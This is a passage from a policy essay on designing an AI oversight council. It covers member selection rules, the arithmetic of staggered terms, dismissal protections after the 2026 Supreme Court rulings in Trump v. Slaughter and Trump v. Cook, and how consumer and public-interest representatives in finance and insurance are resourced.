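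If the example council used this rule to fill one vacant independent seat, a candidate would need three of the five industry votes and five of the nine remaining independent votes. The independents could block someone they regard as a company's friend. An expert who once embarrassed a company could still be appointed over its objection, and its rivals may be happy to vote for that expert. Companies may also share information more readily with overseers they helped to choose. These are good reasons to consider the rule, and Thomas thinks it is the most reliable way to find independent governors whom industry respects.

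But companies may refuse to approve people they respect. Thomas wants governors with the temperament of activist investors, whom companies seldom welcome onto their boards. These investors usually get seats by winning a shareholder vote or threatening one. Requiring industry's consent is likely to exclude many of the people who best fit his description.

The effect could build up over time. For example, if candidates were scored from 1 to 10 on how readily they would delay a model, industry members might accept anyone up to 6 and the independents anyone from 4 upward. Every new independent member would then score between 4 and 6. When independent members with scores of 7 or more retired, nobody with such a high score could replace them. The rule would also keep candidates below 4 out of the independent seats, but the companies elect the industry members without asking the independents, so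 people who would almost never delay a model could still sit on the council.

A deadlock also favors industry, because every unfilled independent seat reduces the independents' majority. If the industry governors rejected every candidate, they could eventually outnumber the independents, unless departing members stayed until someone replaced them.

No AI body has used Thomas's rule, so its effects on real appointments are unknown. The selection of Anthropic's seventh director comes closest, because the Trust and a committee under the founders' influence must both agree on the choice. That should produce a director acceptable to both sides, but it is too early to know whether the director will vote to delay a profitable model, since the company has been public for only a few weeks.

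A smaller veto could keep most of the benefit. The nominating committee could put forward three names at once, the industry members could strike one, and the independents could choose between the other two. Each side in American jury selection has a similar power to remove a limited number of people without giving a reason. The companies could block the candidate they most distrusted but could not keep the seat empty or insist on a favorite. Industry would have a fair complaint if all three candidates were equally hostile to it, which is one reason to let the industry members propose names to the committee.

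### The first slate

Dual approval cannot fill a new council, because there are no sitting independents to cast their half of the votes. Thomas suggests that the law could either name the first independent governors directly or create a selection committee with representatives of industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

Naming the members in a law makes them hard to challenge later, and legislators would probably trade nominations for votes. A committee is slower but can interview candidates and test for conflicts of interest. Who sits on the committee matters a great deal, since the first council members it picks will help choose their successors. If industry and political appointees hold most of the committee's seats, they can shape the council for years without a vote on it.

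Anthropic's board chose the Trust's first five members after a year-long search, and Google chose all eight members of its ethics council. The Trust has survived, so a council can last even when a company selects its members. But only Anthropic judged the merits of the Trust's first members, and each later choice has followed from that one. For a council that oversees a whole industry, the selection committee should dissolve once it has filled the seats, and no company should be able to veto its choices.

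### Selection by lot

If members are chosen by lottery, no one picks the individuals. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes using a lottery to choose a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 Americans. A model's constitution here is the document that sets out the values its developer trains it to follow. After a three-month briefing on AI, members would serve two-year terms and select three constitutions. A developer that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

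Council members would choose among texts from AI labs, research organizations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. CAISI, the government's testing center, would check the texts for gaps and evaluate how models trained on them behave, but would not choose among them. If capabilities changed, CAISI could call the council back to consider amendments.

Frazier turned to a lottery partly because earlier approaches had failed. Facebook once let its users vote on some policies, but too few took part. Its later Oversight Board consists of prominent lawyers, former officials and civil society figures, who in his view have no direct connection to the platform's users. He also worries about "participation washing," in which a company or government consults the public for show.

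The briefing is the weakest part of his plan. Experts from government and industry would compile the materials, and CAISI would probably vet them. Most members would start with little knowledge of AI, so the people who chose their reading could influence them more than any appointer would. A fairer briefing would include sections by the companies' critics, and members could call their own witnesses.

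Many people would also refuse to serve. Organizers of citizens' assemblies often find that only a few percent of the people they invite agree, even when the commitment is a few weekends. A two-year term would be harder still for people with inflexible jobs or small children. Organizers can balance the group by age, region and education, but they can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, which may be why people accepted.

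Citizens chosen by lot don't have to please an appointer or seek reappointment, but no voter or organization can replace them, so some critics object that they are accountable to nobody. This objection is stronger for a body that can delay a product than for one that chooses among published documents, because everyone can see which documents it rejected.

A lottery also works better for a large panel with months to decide than for a few seats on a council that sometimes has a week. If a tenth of the population belongs to some group, the chance that a purely random council of 100 includes none of its members is about 1 in 38,000. For the example council's five public-interest seats, the chance of including none is 59%. Five random people could easily all be healthy, employed and living in cities, and none might know how a hospital installs software.

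Frazier's division of labor suits questions of value, though he concedes that the details may contain fatal flaws. A panel of 100 could spend months deciding how much risk hospitals should bear, and the example council could then apply the answer to particular models.

### Filling the example council's seats

The example council can fill its three kinds of seat in different ways. The companies should elect the five industry members, with one vote per company. When one of the five expert seats is vacant, a mostly independent committee should propose three names, and industry can strike one.

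Outside groups should nominate the public-interest members because these members, more than the others, need a constituency to answer to. To stop anyone from handpicking the most compliant nominee, several groups in the same field could each nominate two candidates who pass the conflict test, and a lottery could choose among them. For example, patients' groups and hospital associations might share one seat, and consumer groups another. The legislature should decide which groups can nominate and review the list every few years, because the people AI harms in 2030 may not yet be organized.

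The supervisor could veto any independent member by giving written reasons, but industry should not be able to veto the public-interest members. Companies already have five votes, and the hospital administrator is valuable to the council partly because she is willing to vote in ways they dislike.

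## Staggering the terms of office

Staggered terms end on different dates, so only a few seats come open at a time and an appointer gains less control over the council. A new president or supervisor has to work for some years with members someone else chose. The number of years depends on the length of the terms, and a designer can calculate it in advance.

### How long terms need to be

Suppose a council has N seats with terms of T years, and the terms end at even intervals, so N/T seats come open each year. If nobody leaves early, an appointer who holds office for A years fills N × A/T seats, or a share of A/T, until A reaches T and the appointer has filled them all. To keep the share below half, T must be more than twice A. Terms must last more than eight years for a president who serves four years to fill less than half the seats, and more than 16 years for one who serves eight.

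The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members with staggered 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president fills two of the seven seats in four years. A president who serves two full terms fills four, a majority. The FTC had five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). By the same calculation, a president would fill about three of those five seats in four years.

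The example council divides its appointments among several groups, but the table shows the worst case, in which one person appoints all 15 members. The fractions are averages over many presidencies.

| Length of term | Seats filled in 4 years | Seats filled in 8 years | Average time since members joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12 | 15 | 2.5 years |
| 6 years | 10 | 15 | 3 years |
| 8 years | 7.5 | 15 | 4 years |
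| 10 years | 6 | 12 | 5 years |
| 14 years | 4.3 | 8.6 | 7 years |
| 17 years | 3.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 years |

With six-year terms, a four-year president fills 10 seats, two more than a majority. With ten-year terms, the president fills six and must persuade at least two of the nine members already there.

The expirations also have to be spread evenly across presidencies. With nine-year terms, a four-year president should fill an average of 6.7 of the 15 seats. But if five terms end together every three years, some presidents will fill five seats and others ten. With ten-year terms, the example council can avoid this by letting one industry seat, one expert seat and one public-interest seat expire every two years. The first members would need terms of two, four, six, eight and ten years, which they could draw by lot.

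### What resignations do to the schedule

The formula assumes that members serve full terms, and at the Federal Reserve they rarely do. Sixteen people who joined the board between 2001 and 2018 had left by March 2023. None served nine consecutive years, and the average stay was about five. That average is slightly low because it omits people who were still serving, such as Jerome Powell, who joined in 2012. Still, if governors stay five years, the president makes five or six appointments in four years instead of two, though some of these fill a seat that the president has already filled once. President Biden appointed four new governors to the seven-member board in one term.

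Lisa Cook joined the Federal Reserve Board in 2022 to finish the last two years of Janet Yellen's term. Biden then nominated her for a full term ending in 2038, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The terms for each seat on the Board run on a fixed schedule, so a resignation doesn't change when later terms end, but it does give the current president an extra appointment.

A few resignations can undo a careful schedule. On the example council with ten-year terms, six seats open as planned during a four-year presidency. If each of the other nine members has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, one or two of them will probably leave early, and the president will fill nearly eight seats on average. At 10% a year, the average is about nine. Members who understand frontier AI may leave even faster, since companies can offer them far more money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit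 Trust, which has one-year terms, has already lost four of its five founding trustees.

Members can also influence who replaces them by choosing when to resign. At the FTC, they customarily time their resignations in a way that helps the other party. Lina Khan, a Democrat, gave up her seat after President Trump replaced her as chair in January 2025, which let him fill it.

Vacancies cause the opposite problem. If a president's opponents block three appointments until the next president takes office, the new president can fill those three seats as well as the usual six, for a total of nine out of 15. Many laws reduce the harm from empty seats by letting members stay until a successor arrives. But members who stay on can lose their seats whenever the appointer chooses a replacement, so they have a reason to please the appointer. If each successor's term starts on the day they arrive, the expiry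 dates also drift and may bunch together. Fixed dates prevent this but give members who arrive late a shorter term.

Actual turnover can matter more than the law. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, 1992) found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover rate of central bank governors predicted inflation better. Part of that relationship may exist because governments tend to replace governors when inflation is high.

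The example council could choose reserves in advance to stop an appointer from gaining by a member's resignation. For an expert seat, the reserve could be the nominee whom industry didn't strike and the independent members didn't choose, and would serve out the term if the expert leaves. For a public-interest seat, the lottery could draw a second nominee. Reserves would have to take the conflict test again before joining, since some will have gone to work for AI companies by then.

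### Arguments for and against slow turnover

Staggered terms keep some experienced members on a council when others leave. When a company makes a promise about a new model, a member who joined six years ago may remember that it broke the same promise about an earlier one. If all the members were replaced at once, the new members would have to learn this from files or from the company.

Staggered terms also make policy change more gradual. Developers plan models many months ahead, so they would have little reason to invest in meeting standards that a council reversed after every election. Marvi Matos Rodriguez, a former member of the board that oversees US science funding, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that six-year terms were meant to let members do significant work that outlasts administrations.

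The third argument is that members who don't depend on the current president can vote against the president's wishes. Long terms help even if the president appointed the member. A governor with 12 years left has less to fear from angering the president than one who needs reappointment next spring. For the same reason, a single long term usually protects independence better than two short ones.

The main objection is that voters may elect a government to change AI policy and then find that it can't. With ten-year terms on the example council, 1.5 seats open each year, so replacing eight members takes more than five years. Chief Justice John Roberts makes a broader version of this argument in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). He writes that when one elected person controls the government's power, the public knows whom to blame and vote out. He adds that insulating officials from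 the president doesn't free them from politics, because they tend to come under the influence of Congress instead.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, replies that accountability must be weighed against stability and impartiality, and that presidents have other ways to influence commissions. They can often choose the chair and shape the budget. The FTC's priorities changed from one administration to the next even when its commissioners were protected from dismissal. A council could adopt the same compromise by letting a new president choose its chair from among the sitting members, which would change the agenda quickly without changing who votes.

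Staggering can also entrench the wrong people. If companies fill several seats with friendly members, a reforming government has to wait for those members to leave. Staggering protects whoever the earlier appointers chose, whether or not they serve the public interest, so careful selection of the first members becomes more important.

Studies of corporate boards give some evidence on entrenchment, because many companies elect only a third of their directors each year. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values than similar companies without them. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017) and found no such loss when companies adopted or dropped staggered terms. They found that staggering was associated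 with gains at companies that depended on innovation or on long relationships with customers and suppliers. Because these studies measure value to shareholders, they provide little evidence on whether staggered councils protect the public, but they suggest that staggering helps most where work takes years to produce results.

The strongest objection in AI is that expertise goes out of date. An expert who began a ten-year term in December 2016 would have joined six months before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models. On an evenly staggered council, the average member joined five years ago if terms last ten years, and three years ago if they last six. Good experts keep learning and the council's staff can brief them, but a member who has spent eight years reading test reports may no longer know what a skilled attacker would try.

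Different terms for different seats would help. If the example council's experts served six years and everyone else ten, a president who filled every seat that opened during a four-year term would appoint three or four experts and four other members, for a total of seven of the 15 seats in most presidencies and eight in the others. The public-interest members could keep the longer term because knowledge of how hospitals work probably goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of how to attack a model, though someone who left a hospital ten years ago will also have missed many changes.

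### Why a fixed term needs protection from dismissal

Staggering terms does not work if the appointer can dismiss members at will. A president who can dismiss the whole council can fill all 15 seats in the first month, however long the terms are. In *Trump v. Cook*, Roberts explains that without some protection from removal, the end date of a term is "a ceiling" on an official's time in office, "not a floor."

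Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 to oversee the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and to advise the government on science. The board has 24 seats with staggered six-year terms, and Mervis (2026) notes in *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation’s Governing Body* that eight members are chosen every two years. A president would normally fill 16 seats, two-thirds of the board, in a single four-year term.

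On April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email, as Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports. Some had terms due to end on May 10, according to NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat*, so the president could have replaced those members about two weeks later without firing them. One of those dismissed, the biologist Roger Beachy, had joined under President Obama, and Trump had reappointed him in 2020.

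The White House later justified the firings by saying that *United States v. Arthrex*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, raised doubts about whether people without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR in *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) that dismissing the members would not solve any such problem, because the law would still give their unconfirmed successors the same powers.

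Congress had dropped Senate confirmation for the board in 2012. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) criticizes the research community for accepting that change without understanding it, and counts the 2026 dismissals among its harmful consequences. Confirmation would not have stopped the firings, but the president would have needed the Senate's approval for replacements. Only Congress can abolish the board, but a board with no members can't approve a budget. In November, two Democratic senators were still complaining that the administration had dismantled it, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*.

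Protection from dismissal would not have solved all of the board's problems. The board's chair told Scientific American that, even before the firings, the White House budget office had ordered the foundation's leaders not to share spending plans with the board, although the law requires the board to approve the budget.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years Congress thought it could prevent such dismissals. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president fire FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later gave similar for-cause protection to dozens of other commissions.

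In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued over the firing.

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it. He found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, when it investigates companies and judges cases against them, and when it sues in federal court.

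Sotomayor objected that the ruling weakens the other safeguards in these agencies. A president can get around a rule that reserves seats for the other party by firing everyone who holds one, and could in theory dismiss commissioners until only the chair remained. Similarly, a law could still require five public-interest members on a federal council, but a president could remove each one who voted against the president's wishes.

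The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. It quotes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Ordering a company to hold back a model for 60 days would almost certainly count as exercising executive power. If Congress made the example council a federal agency, the president could therefore dismiss its members at will.

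An advisory council may be in a better position. Roberts notes that some offices have no executive power, and cites an older case that distinguished suing people from gathering information to help Congress legislate. A council that only investigated models and reported to Congress could argue that it was just gathering information. If that argument succeeded, its members would be secure in office, though the council would have no power to delay anything.

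The ruling also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers" from removal. These officers work under a more senior official, and Congress can let a department head appoint them. Members of a council chosen and supervised by the Commerce Secretary might qualify. The Court had earlier let Congress protect some inferior officers, but Jones Day (2026) warns that *Slaughter* could support arguments that the president can remove them and even civil servants. It would now be risky to design a council that depends on that protection.

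The Congressional Research Service suggests other ways to limit a president's control. Congress could require Senate confirmation of members, a quorum (a minimum number of members at each meeting), or more than a simple majority for decisions. Under a quorum rule, a president who fired most of a council would leave it unable to act until the Senate approved replacements.

If the council loses its quorum, the public's protection depends on whether companies need the council's approval to release a model. If a company may release its model unless the council votes for a delay, a president who wants no delays can fire enough members to break the quorum. If the company needs approval, the same firings would block every release, and companies would press for replacements. Requiring approval therefore discourages mass dismissal, but it would also let a Senate deadlocked over appointments hold up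 harmless models. A time limit on the wait would reduce that harm but also weaken the protection.

### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve exception

The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, after another official accused her of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. No president had fired a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. A lower court let her keep working while she challenged the dismissal, and the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place.

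Roberts, writing again for the majority, found that Trump had not given Cook a proper chance to respond. She was entitled at least to an explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for doing so. The Court also upheld the law that lets presidents remove governors only "for cause." Roberts relied on the history of the country's first two national banks, which were also independent of the president. He said cause must meet a substantial threshold, because otherwise any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

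The Court did not decide whether Trump has good cause to remove Cook, and he can try again with a proper procedure. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that presidents can still fire governors if they establish legal cause more carefully. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow. Three of the four dissenters thought the Court had either said too much at an early stage or misjudged the lower court's order. Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the protection itself was unconstitutional.

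Placing an AI council inside the Federal Reserve would probably not bring it under the exception. In a footnote to the opinion, the Court declined to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy, and testing AI models for hacking skills has little connection to it. A new council also could not easily justify its own exception on historical grounds, because AI oversight has no counterpart to the early national banks.

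Both rulings concern the federal government. A US state could still protect the members of a state council if its own constitution allowed it, and other countries have their own rules.

### Whether a private board escapes dismissal

To get around *Slaughter*, Thomas would give his AI self-regulatory organization a private board that he thinks the president could not dismiss. Its governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

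By the formula, terms of "more than four years" may not be long enough. With five-year terms, 80% of the seats would come open during one presidency, and the supervisor could veto each replacement. Ten-year terms would lower that share to 40%.

The larger question is whether courts would treat the board as private. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court did not treat the auditors' regulator, the PCAOB, as private, even though the law called it a private nonprofit corporation. The SEC appointed the PCAOB's members and could dismiss them only for good cause, and the SEC's own commissioners were thought to have similar protection from the president. The Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection by five votes to four but left the PCAOB otherwise intact.

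PCAOB members serve staggered five-year terms, but this did not prevent a nearly complete change of membership. In June 2021 the SEC, under a new chair, removed the board's chair and invited candidates for all five seats.

Roberts, who also wrote the 2010 opinion, distinguished the PCAOB from private self-regulatory organizations such as FINRA because the government had created it and appointed its members. Thomas's organization would fall between the PCAOB and those private organizations.

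| | FINRA | Thomas's organization | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Industry bodies | A statute, possibly after companies start a voluntary version | A statute |
| Who chooses the board | Member firms and the board | Member firms and the board, with a government veto | The SEC |
| Who can remove members | The board; the SEC, for misconduct after a hearing | Only the board | The SEC |
| Treated as part of government when deciding who can remove its members? | No, according to a district court | Undecided | Yes |

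*Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) offers a more precise test. The Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak as part of the government for free-speech purposes because the government had created it by a special law, to serve public goals, and kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Thomas's organization would probably meet the first two conditions but not the third, since a veto is weaker than a power to appoint. Its position would be worse if the law named the first independent governors, or if a supervisor used its veto until it got the people it wanted.

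Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, has argued that FINRA exercises government power and that its leaders must therefore satisfy the constitutional rules on presidential appointment and removal. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes FINRA as a private corporation in a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC could review the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine. The court limited its ruling to fast-track expulsions and did not decide whether FINRA's leaders were federal officers.

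The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The Justice Department had called it poorly suited to deciding the constitutional questions because Alpine had already won some protection, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). Judge Beryl Howell then dismissed Alpine's complaint. AltsWire reports that she held that FINRA is a private entity and rejected the appointments argument. Her decision supports Thomas, but she is a single trial judge, and neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court has settled the point.

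Even if Thomas wins that argument, his board's governors would be better protected than their decisions. A private regulator stays constitutional by letting a government agency review what it does, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss that agency's leaders. A president who disliked a rule on hacking-capable models would not need to fire any of the board's governors, because the agency could reject the rule, replace it with its own or refuse to approve the organization's budget.

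This would matter for the example council if it were private. A 60-day delay is much milder than expulsion, which can destroy a brokerage, but a company could still argue, as Alpine did, that the order causes harm before any government official has reviewed it. The safest answer would be a quick appeal to the supervisor, perhaps within five days, which would make the delay easier to defend in court and give the White House a way to cancel it.

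Private status is still useful because it keeps the president from firing members to avoid answering their arguments. Members can publish their evidence and vote against the next release, and an administration that overrules them has to do so openly. As with vetoes of candidates, the law could require the administration to give written reasons that a court can review.

Someone must still be able to remove a member who takes bribes or stops attending. Letting a simple majority of the board do it would be dangerous, because five industry members and three independents could expel a public-interest member who kept voting for delays. The example council should require ten votes and a stated reason, such as misconduct or neglect, but never how the member votes. It should also give the accused member the evidence, time to answer it and an appeal to a court.

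## Giving public-interest members the means to act

A public-interest member whom nobody can dismiss is free to vote against a release, but she also has to understand what she is voting on. Suppose the former hospital administrator receives a 300-page test report on the hacking-capable model on Monday and must vote on Friday. She runs her patients' group full-time, and the council pays only her travel costs. The independent experts can judge the report's methods, and the company's representative can call the engineers who wrote it. She has four evenings to prepare, with a company briefing and a summary from the council's staff to help her.

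She can still vote for a delay. But unless she can connect her worry about hospitals to something in the report, other members will have little reason to join her, and she may begin to doubt the worry herself.

### Why a seat alone may change little

Public representatives in older industries are also short of money and staff. When an American power company asks to raise its prices, a consumer advocate often argues the customers' side. *Complex Role of the Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider, 2020) describes these advocates as sparsely funded and thinly staffed, facing utilities that include some of the largest corporations in the world.

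The imbalance exists partly because each member of the public has little at stake. If an insurance rule costs ten million customers $5 each, insurers gain $50 million and can share the cost of defending the rule, but no customer will spend a day fighting over $5. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz explains in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014) how hearing mainly from companies can sway even honest regulators. Companies can also supply more information than anyone else has time to check.

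Sometimes the information that would help the public doesn't exist. In 2009, a witness complained in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that insurers had used customers' credit scores for close to 15 years, yet no state insurance department collected data on how this affected the price or availability of insurance. An advocate who suspected that poorer customers were paying more had no official figures to cite, and briefings from the regulator would not have helped because it had no figures either.

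### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed what they called tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a formal role alongside the regulator and the company. The group could see all the regulator's information, join its negotiations with the company, and take the company to court under the same law if the regulator did nothing.

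Each of these rights would be much weaker without the others. A group needs to see the files to tell whether a settlement is too lenient, and its objections are easy to ignore if it can't sue.

Suppose a captured regulator overlooks 60% of a company's violations. If a public-interest group with access to the same files catches half of those, the company gets away with only 30% of its violations. The gain would be smaller if the group relied on the regulator's own analysis, because it would then tend to miss the same violations.

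A company might also try to win over the public-interest group. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for its place. A patients' group that was lenient with AI companies could lose its role to a rival that had read the same files and could point to what the first group had failed to challenge.

Tripartism can also make enforcement too harsh. Regulators often get problems fixed faster by being lenient with companies that admit them. If a zealous group sued every time, companies would learn to hide their mistakes. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that groups included in the negotiations would come to see when leniency works, but a group whose donors want lawsuits may not.

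The United States has tried a version of this idea in banking through the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires regulators to examine how well banks meet local and minority credit needs. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) describes how community groups could review a bank's record, comment on it and file challenges. Regulators considered the record when the bank asked to merge with another or open a branch, so a bank that wanted approval had a strong reason to negotiate with its critics. Banks set up special units for low- and moderate-income borrowers and invested in community lenders.

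The Roosevelt Institute argues for more public participation, and banks may also have changed their lending for other reasons. Still, the mechanism is plausible because the groups could threaten something the banks wanted. Public participation alone has a weaker reputation. In the 1960s and 1970s, American courts and legislators gave many more groups a say in regulation. By the end of the century, many people thought this had produced gridlock and might have encouraged regulatory capture.

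The example council's public-interest members would have the same kind of leverage as the community groups if a release needed at least two of their votes. A company would then have good reason to answer their questions before the vote. The members would still need someone to help them work out what to ask.

### Watchdogs that investigate but do not decide

After the 2008 financial crisis, several scholars proposed bodies that would rely on information and publicity instead of votes. In 2012, Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, proposed a Public Interest Council as a third participant in financial regulation, alongside bankers and officials. She renewed the proposal in The American Prospect in 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank and two other banks collapsed.

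Omarova's council would include academics, respected public figures who hold no office, and representatives of consumer and public-interest groups. They would have to be independent of the industry and its regulators, and competent in financial regulation. The competence requirement could exclude a tenants' organizer who knew a lot about evictions but little about bank capital.

The council could collect information from regulators and companies, hold hearings, and issue subpoenas, legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. It could ask a regulator to explain its response to a new danger, advise on rules, and report regularly to Congress. But it could not make or enforce rules. Congress would place it outside the executive branch. Omarova leaves open the number of seats, the length of terms and the budget, and acknowledges that many legal and administrative details still need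 work.

In *Guardians of Finance*, the economists Barth, Caprio and Levine (2012) proposed the Sentinel, a body of experts instead of representatives. Its only power would be to demand any information it needed to evaluate financial regulation, so it could not change or reverse rules. According to a description of the proposal published before the book (Econlib, 2011), the Sentinel's only duty would be to assess that regulation continuously and report to the legislature and the executive at least once a year.

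Levine argues that regulators' monopoly on information and expertise left the public and its representatives unable to challenge them. He told Brown University in 2012 that his proposed Sentinel must be independent of both short-term politics and financial markets. Under the design he published in 2010, the president would appoint its senior members, with the Senate's consent, for long, staggered terms. They could never take pay from the financial industry, even after leaving. The Sentinel would pay market salaries to a large staff, including economists, lawyers, former supervisors and people who had worked in finance. It would publish the information it collected, possibly after a delay.

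A watchdog can also work from inside a regulator. In *Regulatory Contrarians*, McDonnell and Schwarcz (2011) define contrarians as people or offices with privileged access to the regulator, enough independence in budget, staff or priorities to criticize it, and the job of reporting on its shortcomings. Ombudsmen who handle complaints, consumer representatives, investigators and research offices can all be contrarians.

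McDonnell and Schwarcz argue that contrarians can "modestly" reduce the risk that regulators fail to adapt to new dangers. They observe that ombudsmen and consumer representatives in finance have been limited to consumer protection. A technology council could easily make the same mistake by consulting its public-interest members on privacy notices but not on which hospital software the testers should attack.

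### Standing bodies and periodic commissions

Judge and Awrey propose in *The Administrative State, Financial Regulation, and the Case for Commissions* that Congress commit itself to creating a temporary commission on finance every ten years. The commission would invite evidence, choose the most important issues, hold public hearings and publish a preliminary report. It could then recommend reforms or set out the options and their drawbacks. A permanent staff could preserve what earlier commissions learned and help Congress set up extra ones after a crisis.

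| | Public Interest Council | Sentinel | Ten-year commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Academics, public figures, consumer and public-interest representatives | Experts, including some from finance | Each Congress decides |
| Time in office | Open | Long, staggered terms | Temporary, with a permanent staff |
| Access to information | Subpoenas, hearings and requests to regulators | Any information from regulators or companies | Research and hearings; subpoenas if Congress grants them |
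| Main product | Regular reports to Congress, and advice on rules | A report at least once a year | A report every ten years |

Judge and Awrey lean toward giving commissions subpoena power, but they warn that a commission could abuse it. They also say that a small commission agrees more easily, but that on a disputed subject such as digital assets, it may do so only because it left out the people who would have objected.

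One example from outside finance is the US dietary guidelines, which the government updates every five years after a committee of doctors and public health officials reviews the research. The 2015 committee spent nearly two years on a report of more than 400 pages. Officials can depart from the committee's advice, but because the report is public, readers can compare it with the guidelines and ask whether the food industry was behind a change on sugar or meat.

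A commission that meets every ten years could not help with a model due out next week. But it could ask whether the example council has been testing for the right dangers, which the council's own members may be reluctant to do. Levine similarly argues that regulators may find it hard to reverse themselves once they have approved a practice. Public-interest members with votes would be in the same position, because they would have their own past decisions to defend.

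### What existing bodies have achieved

Schwarcz's study of insurance describes two ways to strengthen the consumer's side. In "proxy advocacy," an independent government office argues for the public. In "tripartite" programs, the regulator sets up a consumer panel or pays private groups to take part. Schwarcz had firsthand knowledge of the subject, since he is quoted in Insurance Journal's *Consumer Advisors See Pros and Cons to Internet* (2009), an article about consumer advisers to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules.

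The NAIC reimburses these advisers' travel to its meetings but doesn't pay for their time. Schwarcz's university salary gave him time for research that few volunteers could do. For *Reevaluating Standardized Insurance Policies* (2011), he compared insurers' homeowners' policies with the industry's standard form. He found large differences in important parts of the coverage, though many people had assumed that the policies were nearly identical. Most of the differences left customers with less protection than the standard form. Without that evidence, a consumer representative could only have complained that policies were confusing.

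Texas has a proxy advocate with its own staff, the Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC). According to OPIC, it reviews insurers' rates, rules and policy forms, and it can file formal objections and join rate hearings as a party, but the insurance commissioner still decides.

Critics of the office have tried to close it. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Consumers, Competition, and Homeowners' Insurance* (2010) argued that the office's work diverted resources, and that the state should protect consumers by handling complaints and enforcing the law. The foundation estimated that abolishing the office, along with several functions of the state insurance department, would save $2.53 million a year and 43.5 full-time jobs, or about $58,000 a job. By Thomas's estimate of what AI engineers cost, $2.53 million would pay for two, with about half a million dollars left over.

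Under California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, a private group that challenges an insurance rate can recover its reasonable costs from the insurer if it makes a substantial contribution to the decision. This rewards useful work, but the money arrives afterward, so a group without savings may never be able to start.

In Britain, the Financial Services Consumer Panel advises the financial regulator, which appoints its members, pays them and provides its staff. The Treasury must approve the chair. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator had to give the panel written reasons whenever it disagreed with the panel's advice. A 2012 reform replaced this with a duty to consider the advice and publish responses "from time to time," which makes it easier for the regulator to leave an awkward question unanswered.

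The panel spent years campaigning for financial firms to owe customers a duty of care. In 2023 the regulator began enforcing a broad Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. This is probably the panel's most important success, though it shares the credit with other consumer groups that also campaigned and with Parliament, which had ordered the regulator to consult on the question.

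The EU's financial authorities compensate members of their stakeholder groups who come from nonprofit organizations, including for preparation, but do not compensate industry representatives. Since a 2019 reform, a third of a group's members, or all the members who represent one kind of stakeholder, can publish separate advice when the group can't agree. Consumer representatives can therefore publish their own view even when industry members outnumber them, although the authority may still reject it.

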